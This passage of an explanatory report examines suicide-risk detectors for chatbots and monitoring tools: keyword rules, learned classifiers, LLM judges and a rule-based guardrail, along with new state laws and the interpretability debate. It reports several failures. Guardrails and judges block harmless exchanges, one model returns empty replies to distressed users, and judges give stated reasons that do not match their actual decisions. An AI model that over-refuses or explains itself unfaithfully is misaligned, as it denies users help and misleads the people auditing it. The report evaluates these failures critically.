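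But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best judge in Krishnan and colleagues' comparison, was 8.8%. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

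These were mostly judgements about short lists of facts, not conversations with people in distress, and the readers were language models, so the rates may be quite different for crisis messages. The results still suggest treating a stated reason as a prediction and testing it. If a judge's stated reason for flagging the farewell about the dog is the phrase "when I'm gone", an auditor can replace it with "while I'm away this weekend" and run the message again. If the message is still flagged, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

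### Testing a detector from outside

Checks of this kind need test sets, which an auditor can use on any detector they can send messages to, without any explanation from the vendor. The auditor can pair messages that differ in one feature, as in the earlier tests of slang and misspelling, or collect real messages and have experts label them.

The measured error rate is only as accurate as the labels, though. Two more psychiatrists independently rated 20 of the 516 posts in Krishnan and colleagues' data, and no two ratings differed by more than one severity level. This suggests that raters can apply the written definitions consistently, but the other 496 labels still rest on one person's judgement. The researchers chose posts partly to include more examples of the rarer severity levels, and they warn against using the dataset to predict precision in a live service.

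A test also covers only one version of a detector. A vendor can change the model the next day, or train it on a published test set until the scores no longer mean much. An auditor therefore needs test messages the vendor has never seen and has to rerun them after each update.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Experiments give surprisingly little evidence that explanations help people catch a model's errors, which is one reason auditors and reviewers want them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's inputs and weights, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large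 mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This result bears directly on rule lists, because a weighted lexicon gives auditors a similar table of weights.

Later work mostly agrees. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI, shown with explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

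*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of transparency. 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw what the system had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, which meant that agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

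Participants still treated agreement between the sources as evidence. When they could see that the sources agreed, they followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations made decisions more accurate, but apparently because they led people to follow the advice more often, which helps when the advice is right three times in four.

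Crisis flags are usually much less reliable than that. In the earlier example of a million messages, most flags from both detectors were false. If explanations made a reviewer trust the flags more, the reviewer would mostly pass on more false alarms. Showing the reviewer that a keyword rule and a classifier had both fired could have the same effect, because the two often make the same mistakes.

None of these experiments used crisis messages, and there is one reason to expect better results with them. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on an AI system depends more on whether they can check a claim than on whether they see an explanation. Someone pricing an apartment can't easily check the model's answer, but a reviewer who sees "colon" highlighted on a page about punctuation can dismiss the flag in seconds. An explanation that shows the reviewer which text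 to check may therefore help more than one that tries to justify the flag. It would not help with misses, because reviewers don't see explanations for messages the detector didn't flag.

### What the law asks operators to show

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. The enacted text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) requires operators to publish a protocol and to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law does not define that phrase, and either a tested keyword list or a tested classifier could arguably qualify.

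From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report covers how many times the operator referred users to crisis services, along with its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The statute limits the report to the listed items, which do not include recall, precision or any other error rate.

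A count of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. The example classifier would produce almost eight times as many referrals as the written rule from the same messages, and a reader comparing the two totals could mistake this for a difference in how many users were in crisis. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of the law would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary of the results. The final law omits the audit requirement.

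In its published protocol, Anthropic writes that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. It says its approach draws on in-house expertise, outside partners and evidence-based frameworks, but does not name the frameworks. The protocol describes part of the policy, such as its coverage of fiction, but gives no criteria for borderline messages, no threshold and no error rates. It refers readers to a blog post for more on evaluation. A user could not learn from the protocol why a particular message had produced a banner.

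Other states have followed California. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares California's law with those of Oregon and Washington, which take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Standard for detection | What operators must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Evidence-based methods | Protocol; yearly referral count from July 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Evidence-based methods, covering intent as well as ideation | Protocol; yearly referral count |
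| Washington HB 2225 | Reasonable methods, covering eating disorders as well | Protocol, including detection safeguards; yearly referral count |

None of the three sets a minimum recall or requires operators to publish false-alarm rates. By September 2026, twelve states had laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Only some of these laws require operators to post their protocols. New York, which already had one of these laws, added a child safety law for chatbots in October (Holt, 2026, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*).

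California brought audits back in September 2026 with SB 1119, which protects users under 18. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must describe how it tested for those risks and justify any decision to use only public benchmarks. The first independent audits are due by January 2029, and new ones are due every two years after that. Auditors will have access to all documentation they reasonably need, and their reports must document how the operator tested whether its safeguards work. That could include a detector's recall and precision, but the law does not name either measure.

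A mistaken flag also has more serious consequences under the new law. When an operator decides that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and doing so would not endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a helpline. This requirement is somewhat narrower than the one described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), which reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

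Parents won't be able to read the full audits. Operators must post a high-level summary, and any report the attorney general obtains is confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, which probably leaves out many smaller companion apps.

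## Experiments that combine written rules with learned models

A hybrid detector combines rules written by people with a model trained on data. How much an auditor can check depends on where the rules sit in the detector and whether they determine the final decision. Researchers and companies have tried four main designs.

| Design | What people write | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
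| Lexicon as a screen | A word list that selects messages | Judges the selected messages | Cerebral's detector |
| Lexicon in training | Phrases grouped by risk factor | Learns to predict where they occur, then to detect risk | SR-BERT |
| Written policy | Definitions and criteria | Decides whether a message meets them | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Fact extraction | Rules that turn facts into a verdict | Answers factual questions | The guardrail from Lyu and colleagues |

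### A word list in front of a model

Cerebral used a word list to select messages for a classifier, and Bloom and colleagues used one to select messages for GPT-4o mini. In both cases, the second stage removed many false alarms but could not recover messages the list had excluded.

Suppose the rule set in the earlier four-message example sent every message with at least 1 point to an LLM judge, instead of flagging messages with 3. The judge would receive the explicit statement, the joke about losing a game and "I don't want to kill myself, I'm just tired," and could use context to interpret the last two. But it would never receive the farewell about the dog, which scored 0.

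An auditor can find out exactly which messages a word list excludes and read a sample of them to look for misses. That is harder when the first stage is a learned model. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, a small transformer classifies the explicit cases in which it has high confidence and passes ambiguous ones to a second stage. The transformer might send on a farewell that contains none of the listed words, but an auditor can't read its parameters to find out which other farewells it would screen out.

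### A lexicon as training material

SR-BERT (Suicide Risk-BERT) is a transformer that learns from a lexicon only during training. In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) tested it on 17,654 Hebrew chats from Sahar, the Israeli crisis hotline that also supplied the data for Levi-Belz and colleagues. Sahar's volunteers had labelled about 3,100 of the chats as containing suicidal thoughts.

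Psychologists built the lexicon from theories of suicide, clinical questionnaires and 200 real chats. Its phrases fall into categories such as hopelessness and feeling like a burden. Because a shortened lexicon had worked better in preliminary tests, training used only five categories: loss of hope, self-injury, lack of belonging, previous suicide attempts and depression.

In *Combining domain knowledge with large language models for predicting suicide risk*, Izmaylov, Segal and colleagues use software to count the sentences in each chat that contain a phrase from each category. The software then hides about 80% of the sentences, and the model learns to predict the counts for the whole chat from the rest. If the hidden part includes "there's no point any more", for example, the model may have to infer hopelessness from a visible remark about no longer applying for jobs. This teaches it which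 other wording tends to accompany the listed phrases. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the volunteers' labels.

SR-BERT also represents each message separately, along with who sent it, and then combines the messages. It can therefore process a long chat in full and use the counsellor's questions to interpret the caller's answers.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
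| Lexicon counts with a learned classifier | 55.1% | 67.2% | 0.765 |
| Earlier transformer combined with a lexicon | 60.4% | 70.9% | 0.913 |
| SR-BERT without the lexicon training | 72.9% | 68.4% | 0.921 |
| SR-BERT with the lexicon training | 78.3% | 68.9% | 0.921 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because the models differ only in the lexicon training. This training raised recall by 5.4 percentage points with almost no change in precision. The test set contained 15% of the chats, so the model detected about 25 more of the roughly 465 suicidal callers. The AUC didn't change, which means the model was no better overall at ranking suicidal chats above the others. However, Izmaylov and colleagues found that precision was higher at most thresholds with recall above 50%.

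The larger gain, from 60.4% to 72.9%, came before the lexicon training was added. The earlier transformer used only the caller's messages and cut off long chats, so much of SR-BERT's advantage probably comes from using the whole conversation.

The lexicon training helped most when chats contained no explicit terms. Izmaylov and colleagues removed every test chat that contained a phrase such as "commit suicide" and compared the two versions of SR-BERT on the rest. They used F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The lexicon training raised F2 from about 35% to about 53% on these chats, and from 72% to 76% on the full test set. A lexicon can therefore help a model detect risk in chats without explicit phrases, although the result rests on a single random split of data from one hotline.

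The evidence is much more limited for chats involving imminent danger, where counsellors call the authorities. The researchers trained a second model to pick out these chats from the ones SR-BERT had flagged. For training, they repeated the rare imminent cases, removed some of the others, and created new versions of chats by swapping lexicon phrases for others in the same category. Recall was 52% without the phrase replacement and 61% with it. These percentages imply that the test set had only 23 imminent cases, of which the model found 12 without the replacement and 14 with it.

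An auditor who knows every phrase in the lexicon still can't work out why SR-BERT flagged a chat, because training turned those phrases into changes across millions of parameters. Grimland and colleagues describe their study as opening the "black box", but the regression they used for this measured the association between lexicon categories and the volunteers' labels. Hopelessness had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of about 2.1. This is useful information about the callers, but it doesn't show how SR-BERT weighs hopelessness.

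The regression is more useful to people who write rules. Loneliness, a well-known risk factor, was not significantly associated with the suicide-risk label, and mentions of bullying were associated with slightly lower odds of it. Grimland and colleagues suggest that many callers with known risk factors contact the hotline in distress without being suicidal. Rules that added points for loneliness and bullying because they appear in the suicide literature would probably have raised false alarms on this hotline.

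Separate explanations might help counsellors who use a model like this. In a user study in *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support* (2026), hotline counsellors rated explanations as more helpful and easier to understand when an added layer restated them in more general terms. These ratings don't show whether the counsellors became better at noticing the model's errors.

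### A model that applies a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that take a written policy and a piece of text and classify whether the text falls under the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts them with conventional safety classifiers, which are never given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of examples that people labelled according to it. Like an LLM judge, gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy with each text, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the model.

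The models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download them, so crisis services that can't send private conversations to an outside company can still use them. One such service is the helpline whose data Low and colleagues could analyse only on their own computers. If an operator records the policy and the model version, an auditor can also run the same detector on new test messages, which is impossible when a vendor changes a hosted model without notice.

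OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports tests of the models on two general moderation datasets. Both sizes had an F1 of 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation data, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking's 81.0%. The models therefore apply policies well for their size, but neither dataset measures how well they find indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also tested them in several languages, but only as chatbots. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* notes that this doesn't directly assess how well they classify text under a supplied policy.

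One limit OpenAI states is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so it suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks. This agrees with the labelled tests, in which detectors with plenty of relevant training data often beat more general ones. But a new crisis service is unlikely to have tens of thousands of expert labels, so a written policy may be the better starting point.

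The second limit is that the models are slow and need a lot of computing power, so they are hard to run on every message. For self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content. An internal model called Safety Reasoner, on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, then reviews the selected content against a detailed set of categories. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. This arrangement relies on first-stage classifiers whose criteria can't be read, and the written policy is never applied to messages they leave out.

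Developers can use policies that others have written. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes a set that OpenAI published that March for protecting teenagers. Outsiders can read such a policy and object to its definitions, but they still have to test how the model applies it.

### Facts from a model, verdicts from rules

Lyu and colleagues limit the model to answering questions about a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Written rules then decide whether the reply can go to the user. The research team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them:

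1. **Crisis resources.** If the message indicates a crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911.
2. **Referral.** If severity is moderate or higher, the reply must suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
3. **Medication.** The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication that it names.
4. **No encouragement.** In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target, such as a calorie limit, or approve of the behaviour.

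The rules calculate severity from six of the facts. Four are crisis signals: thoughts of or steps toward harm, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about medication quantities. Any one of them makes the severity "crisis". Otherwise severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how much the person's symptoms impair daily life.

If a reply fails the crisis-resources check, the guardrail replaces it with a message containing crisis resources. The guardrail also blocks replies that fail the medication or encouragement check. If only the referral is missing, it keeps the reply and adds a line recommending professional help.

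The language model can also return an uncertain result. The guardrail then uses the more cautious value, a policy known as failing closed. An uncertain crisis signal counts as present, uncertain distress counts as high, and an uncertain context counts as self-harm. The researchers chose this policy, and the clinicians later agreed to keep it.

Because the rules work on sixteen facts instead of free text, a computer can check every case. The researchers confirmed that each of the 393,216 valid combinations leads to exactly one verdict and that a reply passes only when it fails no check. They also used Z3, a program that proves or disproves logical statements, to prove seven properties of the rules. One is that an eating-disorder conversation below crisis severity never triggers the crisis-resources check, an exception that one of the clinicians requested. After a rule change, Z3 can repeat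 the proofs in seconds.

No person could do this by reading, as with the 810,000 pairs of entries in the clinical-notes lexicon. But the proofs cover only the step from facts to verdict. If the model misses a crisis signal in a message, the verdict will be wrong even though the rules were applied correctly.

### One conversation from facts to verdict

In this hypothetical example, the user sends the earlier message, "I don't want to kill myself, I'm just tired," and the chatbot drafts the reply, "That sounds exhausting. It may help to talk to a therapist, and you can always call a crisis line." The answers below are invented.

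| Fact | Answer | Value the rules use |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of or steps toward harm | Can't tell | Yes |
| Acute spike in distress | No | No |
| Lethal means mentioned | No | No |
| Question about medication quantities | No | No |
| Distress | Moderate | Moderate |
| Impairment | None | None |
| Context | Neither self-harm nor disordered eating | Same |
| Reply offers a crisis resource | Yes | Yes |
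| Reply contains 988 or 911 | No, by text match | No |
| Reply suggests a professional | Yes | Yes |
| Reply names a medication, gives a dose, gives instructions (three facts) | No to each | No |
| Reply gives a numeric target, approves of harmful behaviour (two facts) | No to each | No |
| Reply validates the user's emotion | Yes | Recorded but not used |

The guardrail treats the uncertain first answer as "yes", so the severity is "crisis". The reply passes three checks but fails the crisis-resources check because it mentions a crisis line without giving the number. The guardrail replaces the reply with a message containing crisis resources, and records which check failed and which fact it had filled in.

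An auditor can see from this record that the verdict depends on one uncertain answer. If the model had answered "no", severity would have been moderate, and suggesting a therapist would have been enough for the draft to pass. The draft would also have passed if it had included "988". With an LLM judge, the auditor would have to test such changes one at a time.

### The same model as a judge

Lyu and colleagues tested what the rules add by comparing the guardrail with an LLM judge on 294 single exchanges. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, but the judge received the full text of the rules and gave its verdict directly. The two agreed on the final verdict in only 104 cases (35%).

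The clinicians had labelled 94 of the messages, which allowed the researchers to count errors on the crisis-resources check.

| Result | Guardrail | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed violations | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Plainly harmless exchanges blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The guardrail clearly flagged harmless conversations more often. The equal number of misses is weak evidence that the miss rates are equal, because with 13 cases the 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 2% to 45%. The guardrail's false alarms must come from answers that treated a message as a crisis, or as self-harm, when the clinicians did not. They can't come from overlooking a number in the reply, since a text match finds those reliably.

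The judge made a different mistake, flagging replies for lacking a crisis resource when they contained one. It did this for 55 of the 65 replies, across all 294 exchanges, that included 988 or 911. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, it answered correctly for 54, so it could find the number but failed to apply the rule about it. Letting the judge write out its reasoning hardly helped, because it still flagged 54 such replies.

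The guardrail can't make this mistake, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the judge didn't receive the result of the text match. A developer could give it that result, or override its objection whenever the number is present. Either change would remove this known error, but the judge's other decisions would still not be traceable.

The judge also applied the rule against encouragement too broadly. It flagged 106 violations, but 19 of the 20 that the first author reviewed contained neither a numeric target nor approval of the behaviour. Having the judge write out its reasoning did help here, reducing the number flagged to 35.

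When the researchers allowed some randomness in the model's answers, the guardrail's verdict changed in 37 of the 294 exchanges and the judge's in 30. The researchers could trace all 37 of the guardrail's changes to particular facts, but had no way to trace the judge's. The guardrail also took about 14 seconds per exchange, compared with 4 for the judge, a noticeable delay for someone waiting for a reply.

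### A revision that raised blocking from 6% to 16%

The clinicians' decisions led to a revised set of rules and questions. One decision made self-injury without suicidal intent a trigger for crisis resources. Another narrowed the definition of an acute spike in distress to exclude, for example, frustration about a breakup. On the labelled messages, the revision raised the crisis signal's specificity from 28% to 61% but lowered its recall from 94% to 83%.

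The researchers then tested both versions on 500 new exchanges, with user messages from a benchmark of borderline health questions designed to detect excessive refusals. The old version blocked 30 replies (6.0%) and the new one blocked 80 (16.0%), although the narrower definition should have reduced blocking.

Because the guardrail stores its facts, the researchers could combine the old facts with the new rules and the new facts with the old rules.

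| Replies blocked, of 500 | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts | 30 | 29 to 31 (one outcome changed) |
| New facts | 74 | 80 |

With the new facts, the new rules account for only 6 of the 50 additional blocks. The other 44 also appeared under the old rules, so they came from the model's answers to the reworded questions.

Most of the problem came from 56 exchanges. The narrower definition of acute distress led the model to output "can't tell" in a format the software couldn't read at first. An automatic repair recovered the answers, but the guardrail treated uncertain distress as a crisis and blocked all 56 replies. Among the other 444 exchanges, the new version blocked 5.4%, slightly less than the old version's 6.5%.

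This is the best evidence in the report for the practical value of readable rules, because the researchers could identify the question that needed rewriting. If an LLM judge had started blocking more replies after a prompt change, a developer could have measured the increase but would have had no stored facts to help separate its causes.

Only 56 of the 500 exchanges passed unchanged, and these were not the 56 with unreadable answers. Another 364 received an extra line recommending professional help, 359 of them because the model couldn't grade distress or impairment. The instructions didn't specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "can't tell", which may explain many of those 359 cases.

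If uncertain facts had counted as absent, the guardrail would have blocked 24 replies instead of 80. Human reviewers would have had to read 431 of the 500 exchanges if every one with an uncertain fact had been sent to them. The clinicians saw the measured drawbacks of the cautious policy on uncertain facts and kept it, but there is no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss. The researchers conclude that the guardrail isn't ready for use.

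The clinicians belonged to the research team, and when their labels differed, the more experienced clinician's label usually became the reference. The guardrail also judges one exchange at a time, so it can miss danger that builds up over a conversation. The people who traced the blocking problem had designed the system, and nobody has yet tested whether the stored facts would help an independent auditor find such errors.

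### Rules for what happens after a flag

Detecting a crisis is only useful if the response is adequate. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and finalised a list of criteria for each conversation, such as recognising the distress, calming the situation and directing the user to help. A panel of three language models decided which criteria each reply met.

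The models recognised crises more reliably than they directed users to help. Of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% omitted at least one action the clinicians had specified for directing the user to help. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that in 94.5% the model had still offered a route to human help at some point in the conversation. In 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. The usual failure was advice that was too general or lacked a step the situation called for. In 18% the final reply offered no route to help. Because 35.3% of recognised crises received an incomplete response, these shares suggest that about 6% of recognised crises ended with a reply that offered no route to help, and about 2% had none at any point.

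A simple written rule can fix part of this. Once any kind of detector has flagged a message, software can check whether the reply contains a helpline number and add one if it doesn't. Because 23% of the incomplete responses named no crisis line or emergency service, such a rule might help in about 8% of recognised crises. Another test also supports using a rule outside the model. When Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion they had missed, the models usually chose their own reply instead. They could identify the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion's wording, so most of these omissions were not due to a failure to understand it. The models may sometimes have been right to disagree with the clinicians, but an operator that wants every flagged user to get a number can use a rule to ensure this without changing how the model chooses between replies.

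The operator has to choose the fixed response carefully. One hosted model in the study returned nothing in 7.5% of the conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with escalating agitation and 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A rule that replaces any empty reply with a short message and a helpline number would be easy to write and check.

The study tested models with a standard instruction and without the helpline banners that some chatbots add, so it may overstate how often users of those products see no helpline number. Because the users were simulated, the transcripts also can't show whether a number helped anyone. Newer models seem to be improving in obvious cases. An August 2026 evaluation of 77 AI model versions by the research organisation Transluce found much better responses to users in clear crisis but continuing problems with fiction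 and role-play about suicide.

Rules for the response have the same weakness as keyword rules for detection because both check for particular text. The text match that Lyu and colleagues use would pass a reply that told someone not to bother calling 988 and fail one that gave a British user the correct local number. A list of local numbers would solve the second problem. Checking for phone numbers would not help much with de-escalation, which depends on what the person has just written. The median model in DistressBench met only 46% of the weighted criteria for de-escalation.

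## When a more legible detector is worth missed cases

A detector is legible if outsiders can read its conditions and work out why it raised a flag. Written rules are usually easier to read than learned models but usually catch fewer cases, so an operator who wants a legible detector may have to accept some misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what a flag triggers and on whether anyone will check the detector's rules and flags.

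### The two arguments

The argument for legibility rests on three premises:

1. An operator that acts on someone's words owes that person a reason.
2. Errors that nobody can see tend to persist.
3. Someone has to be able to correct the detector.

The more serious the action a detector prompts, the stronger the duty to explain it. If a principal questions a student about an essay, the student needs to know which words raised concern, while someone who sees a helpline banner can just close it. But the school can explain this by quoting the essay, whatever kind of detector flagged it.

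GoGuardian's records support the claim about hidden errors. Outsiders traced hundreds of flags to the word "colon" but never learned why the company's learned model flagged a calculator. Those errors were all false alarms, though, and misses are hard to see in a word list too, because a reader has to think of a phrase before noticing that it isn't there.

The premise about correction holds in practice only if a specific person has the time and authority to fix the keyword list. Without such a person, a list that could be fixed in minutes will keep missing the same cases.

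The argument for performance is that a missed crisis may end in a death, and that an operator can trust a detector whose errors it has measured, even if nobody understands how the detector works. Fifty extra detections would not save fifty lives, since most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide and a flag helps only if the response to it helps. Still, being able to identify the rule that failed does not help the person whose crisis was missed.

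Child protection offers a recent example of trust through measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card (OpenAI, 2026) that has sections on performance across demographic groups, precision in live use and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card in a field where platforms had relied on a handful of opaque classifiers. They praised the evaluation data, which lets other platforms use the classifier well without knowing why it flags a given image. A similar card for a crisis detector would need labels that experts accept, and experts often disagree about suicide risk.

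### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county.

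An algorithm learned those three rules from data. Rudin is therefore defending readable models in general, and a handwritten keyword list is only one kind, probably not the most accurate. The learning algorithm looks for the list that minimises:

share of cases misclassified + *λ* × number of conditions

Here *λ* sets how much accuracy the algorithm will give up for a more legible list. At *λ* = 0.01, it will give up one percentage point of accuracy to remove one condition. That setting would be far too high for crisis detection, where a list that never flags anything is wrong only 0.05% of the time, so no condition could improve accuracy enough to be kept. A developer would have to give misses far more weight, or train on data with many more crises.

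Rudin also explains why accurate, readable models should often exist. With a limited dataset, many models usually predict almost as well as the best one, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. She adds that readability can improve accuracy over time. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results exposed problems in the data, and fixing them improved accuracy significantly.

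She argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute for using a legible one. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. This is a problem for projects such as *J-Miner* (2026), which aims to recover the decision logic of a fine-tuned language model as compact rules. When the events to be detected are rare, high overall agreement between the rules and the model is as uninformative as high accuracy, so the comparison has to focus on the flagged messages.

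HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a paper in which Babic and colleagues make the same distinction between a readable model and a readable approximation of an opaque one. They conclude that the case for requiring such approximations in health care is weaker than it seems. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximation can still make clinicians working with an AI system more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments can test this, and so far explanations have a poor record of helping people notice a model's mistakes.

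Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. That rule would not help when the readable detector misses more people. Her weaker proposal is more useful here. It would require a company that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so the public would at least know the size of the gap.

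Her answer to the worry about evasion fits crisis detection poorly. She argues that people can game a system mostly because it measures the wrong thing, and that raising a credit score, for example, should mean becoming more creditworthy. But a suicidal teenager who avoids the listed words is in just as much danger.

### London's case for testing first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put tested reliability before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully explained. Some well-explained treatments did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit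 to patients offsets the lost accuracy.

In one disputed example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care and was wrong only as a guide to who needs care. On this view, the remedy is to validate a model for one specific decision and forbid its use for others.

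Crisis detectors can have the same fault. One trained on past police call-outs learns to predict when counsellors called the police, which is not quite the same as who was in danger. Reading the weights might reveal this, but so might checking what the labels recorded.

London wants developers to do more than choose the system that scores best. He wants them to test it on varied real-world data, compare it with existing practice in prospective trials and keep auditing it after release. His argument therefore doesn't support using an untested black box. Few deployed crisis detectors have earned trust by this standard, since even the careful audit of Ash left its classifier's recall uncertain.

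The analogy with medicine also has limits. A patient has usually asked for help, and a doctor can order another test before treating them, whereas a monitored student hasn't asked for help, and the response to an alert may be a police visit. London argues that validation protects people from arbitrary power because it restricts a system to tasks at which it has proved reliable. That protects people on average, but someone wrongly accused needs to contest their own case, and a low error rate doesn't help them do so.

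*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to London on practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that preference alone is a reason to build interpretable ones, because an accurate detector helps nobody if counsellors ignore its flags. This argument applies to alerts that staff must act on, but hardly to a banner that software displays automatically.

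### Whether the trade-off exists for text

Surveys still disagree about whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) holds that one generally falls as the other rises, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as contentious. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off.

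Most of this evidence concerns structured data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of arrests, and Rudin's own claim is strongest for data of that kind. A message has no such columns, so someone has to turn it into meaningful features first, and that step can miss an indirect farewell or a joke.

In the labelled crisis tests, readable models with plenty of local training data performed almost as well as language models or slightly better, which fits Rudin's idea that many different models can perform about equally well. But a word-count model with tens of thousands of weights is readable only in principle, and a list short enough for a person to check might do worse against language models. On news articles, *LinguaSynth* (2025) places its readable logistic regression between simple word-count models and deep networks on a chart of performance and complexity.

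Newer designs try to get readable features from a language model. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first rates a text on understandable concepts, then bases its decision only on those ratings. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to hate speech and responses to it, using simple adjectives as the concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many such methods have only one concept stage, near the output, and tries to make a transformer's intermediate steps easier to audit too.

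For a crisis detector, the concepts might be "hopeless", "joking" and "saying goodbye". An auditor could then see that a message about a dog scored high on "saying goodbye", and could test how a lower score would change the result. The auditor still couldn't see why the message had scored high. The guardrail from Lyu and colleagues has the same limit. So for text, the trade-off is probably smaller than the usual chart of accuracy against readability suggests, but there is no good reason yet to assume it is zero.

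### Fifty cases at the same number of alarms

Suppose a rule and a classifier each raise 1,350 alarms per million messages, of which 500 are true cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 350 | 400 |
| True cases missed | 150 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 950 |

The classifier misses fewer cases and raises fewer false alarms. The rule's legibility could make up for this if it helped auditors find missed cases and repair the rule, or if people could see why a conversation was flagged and get false alarms cancelled before they did harm.

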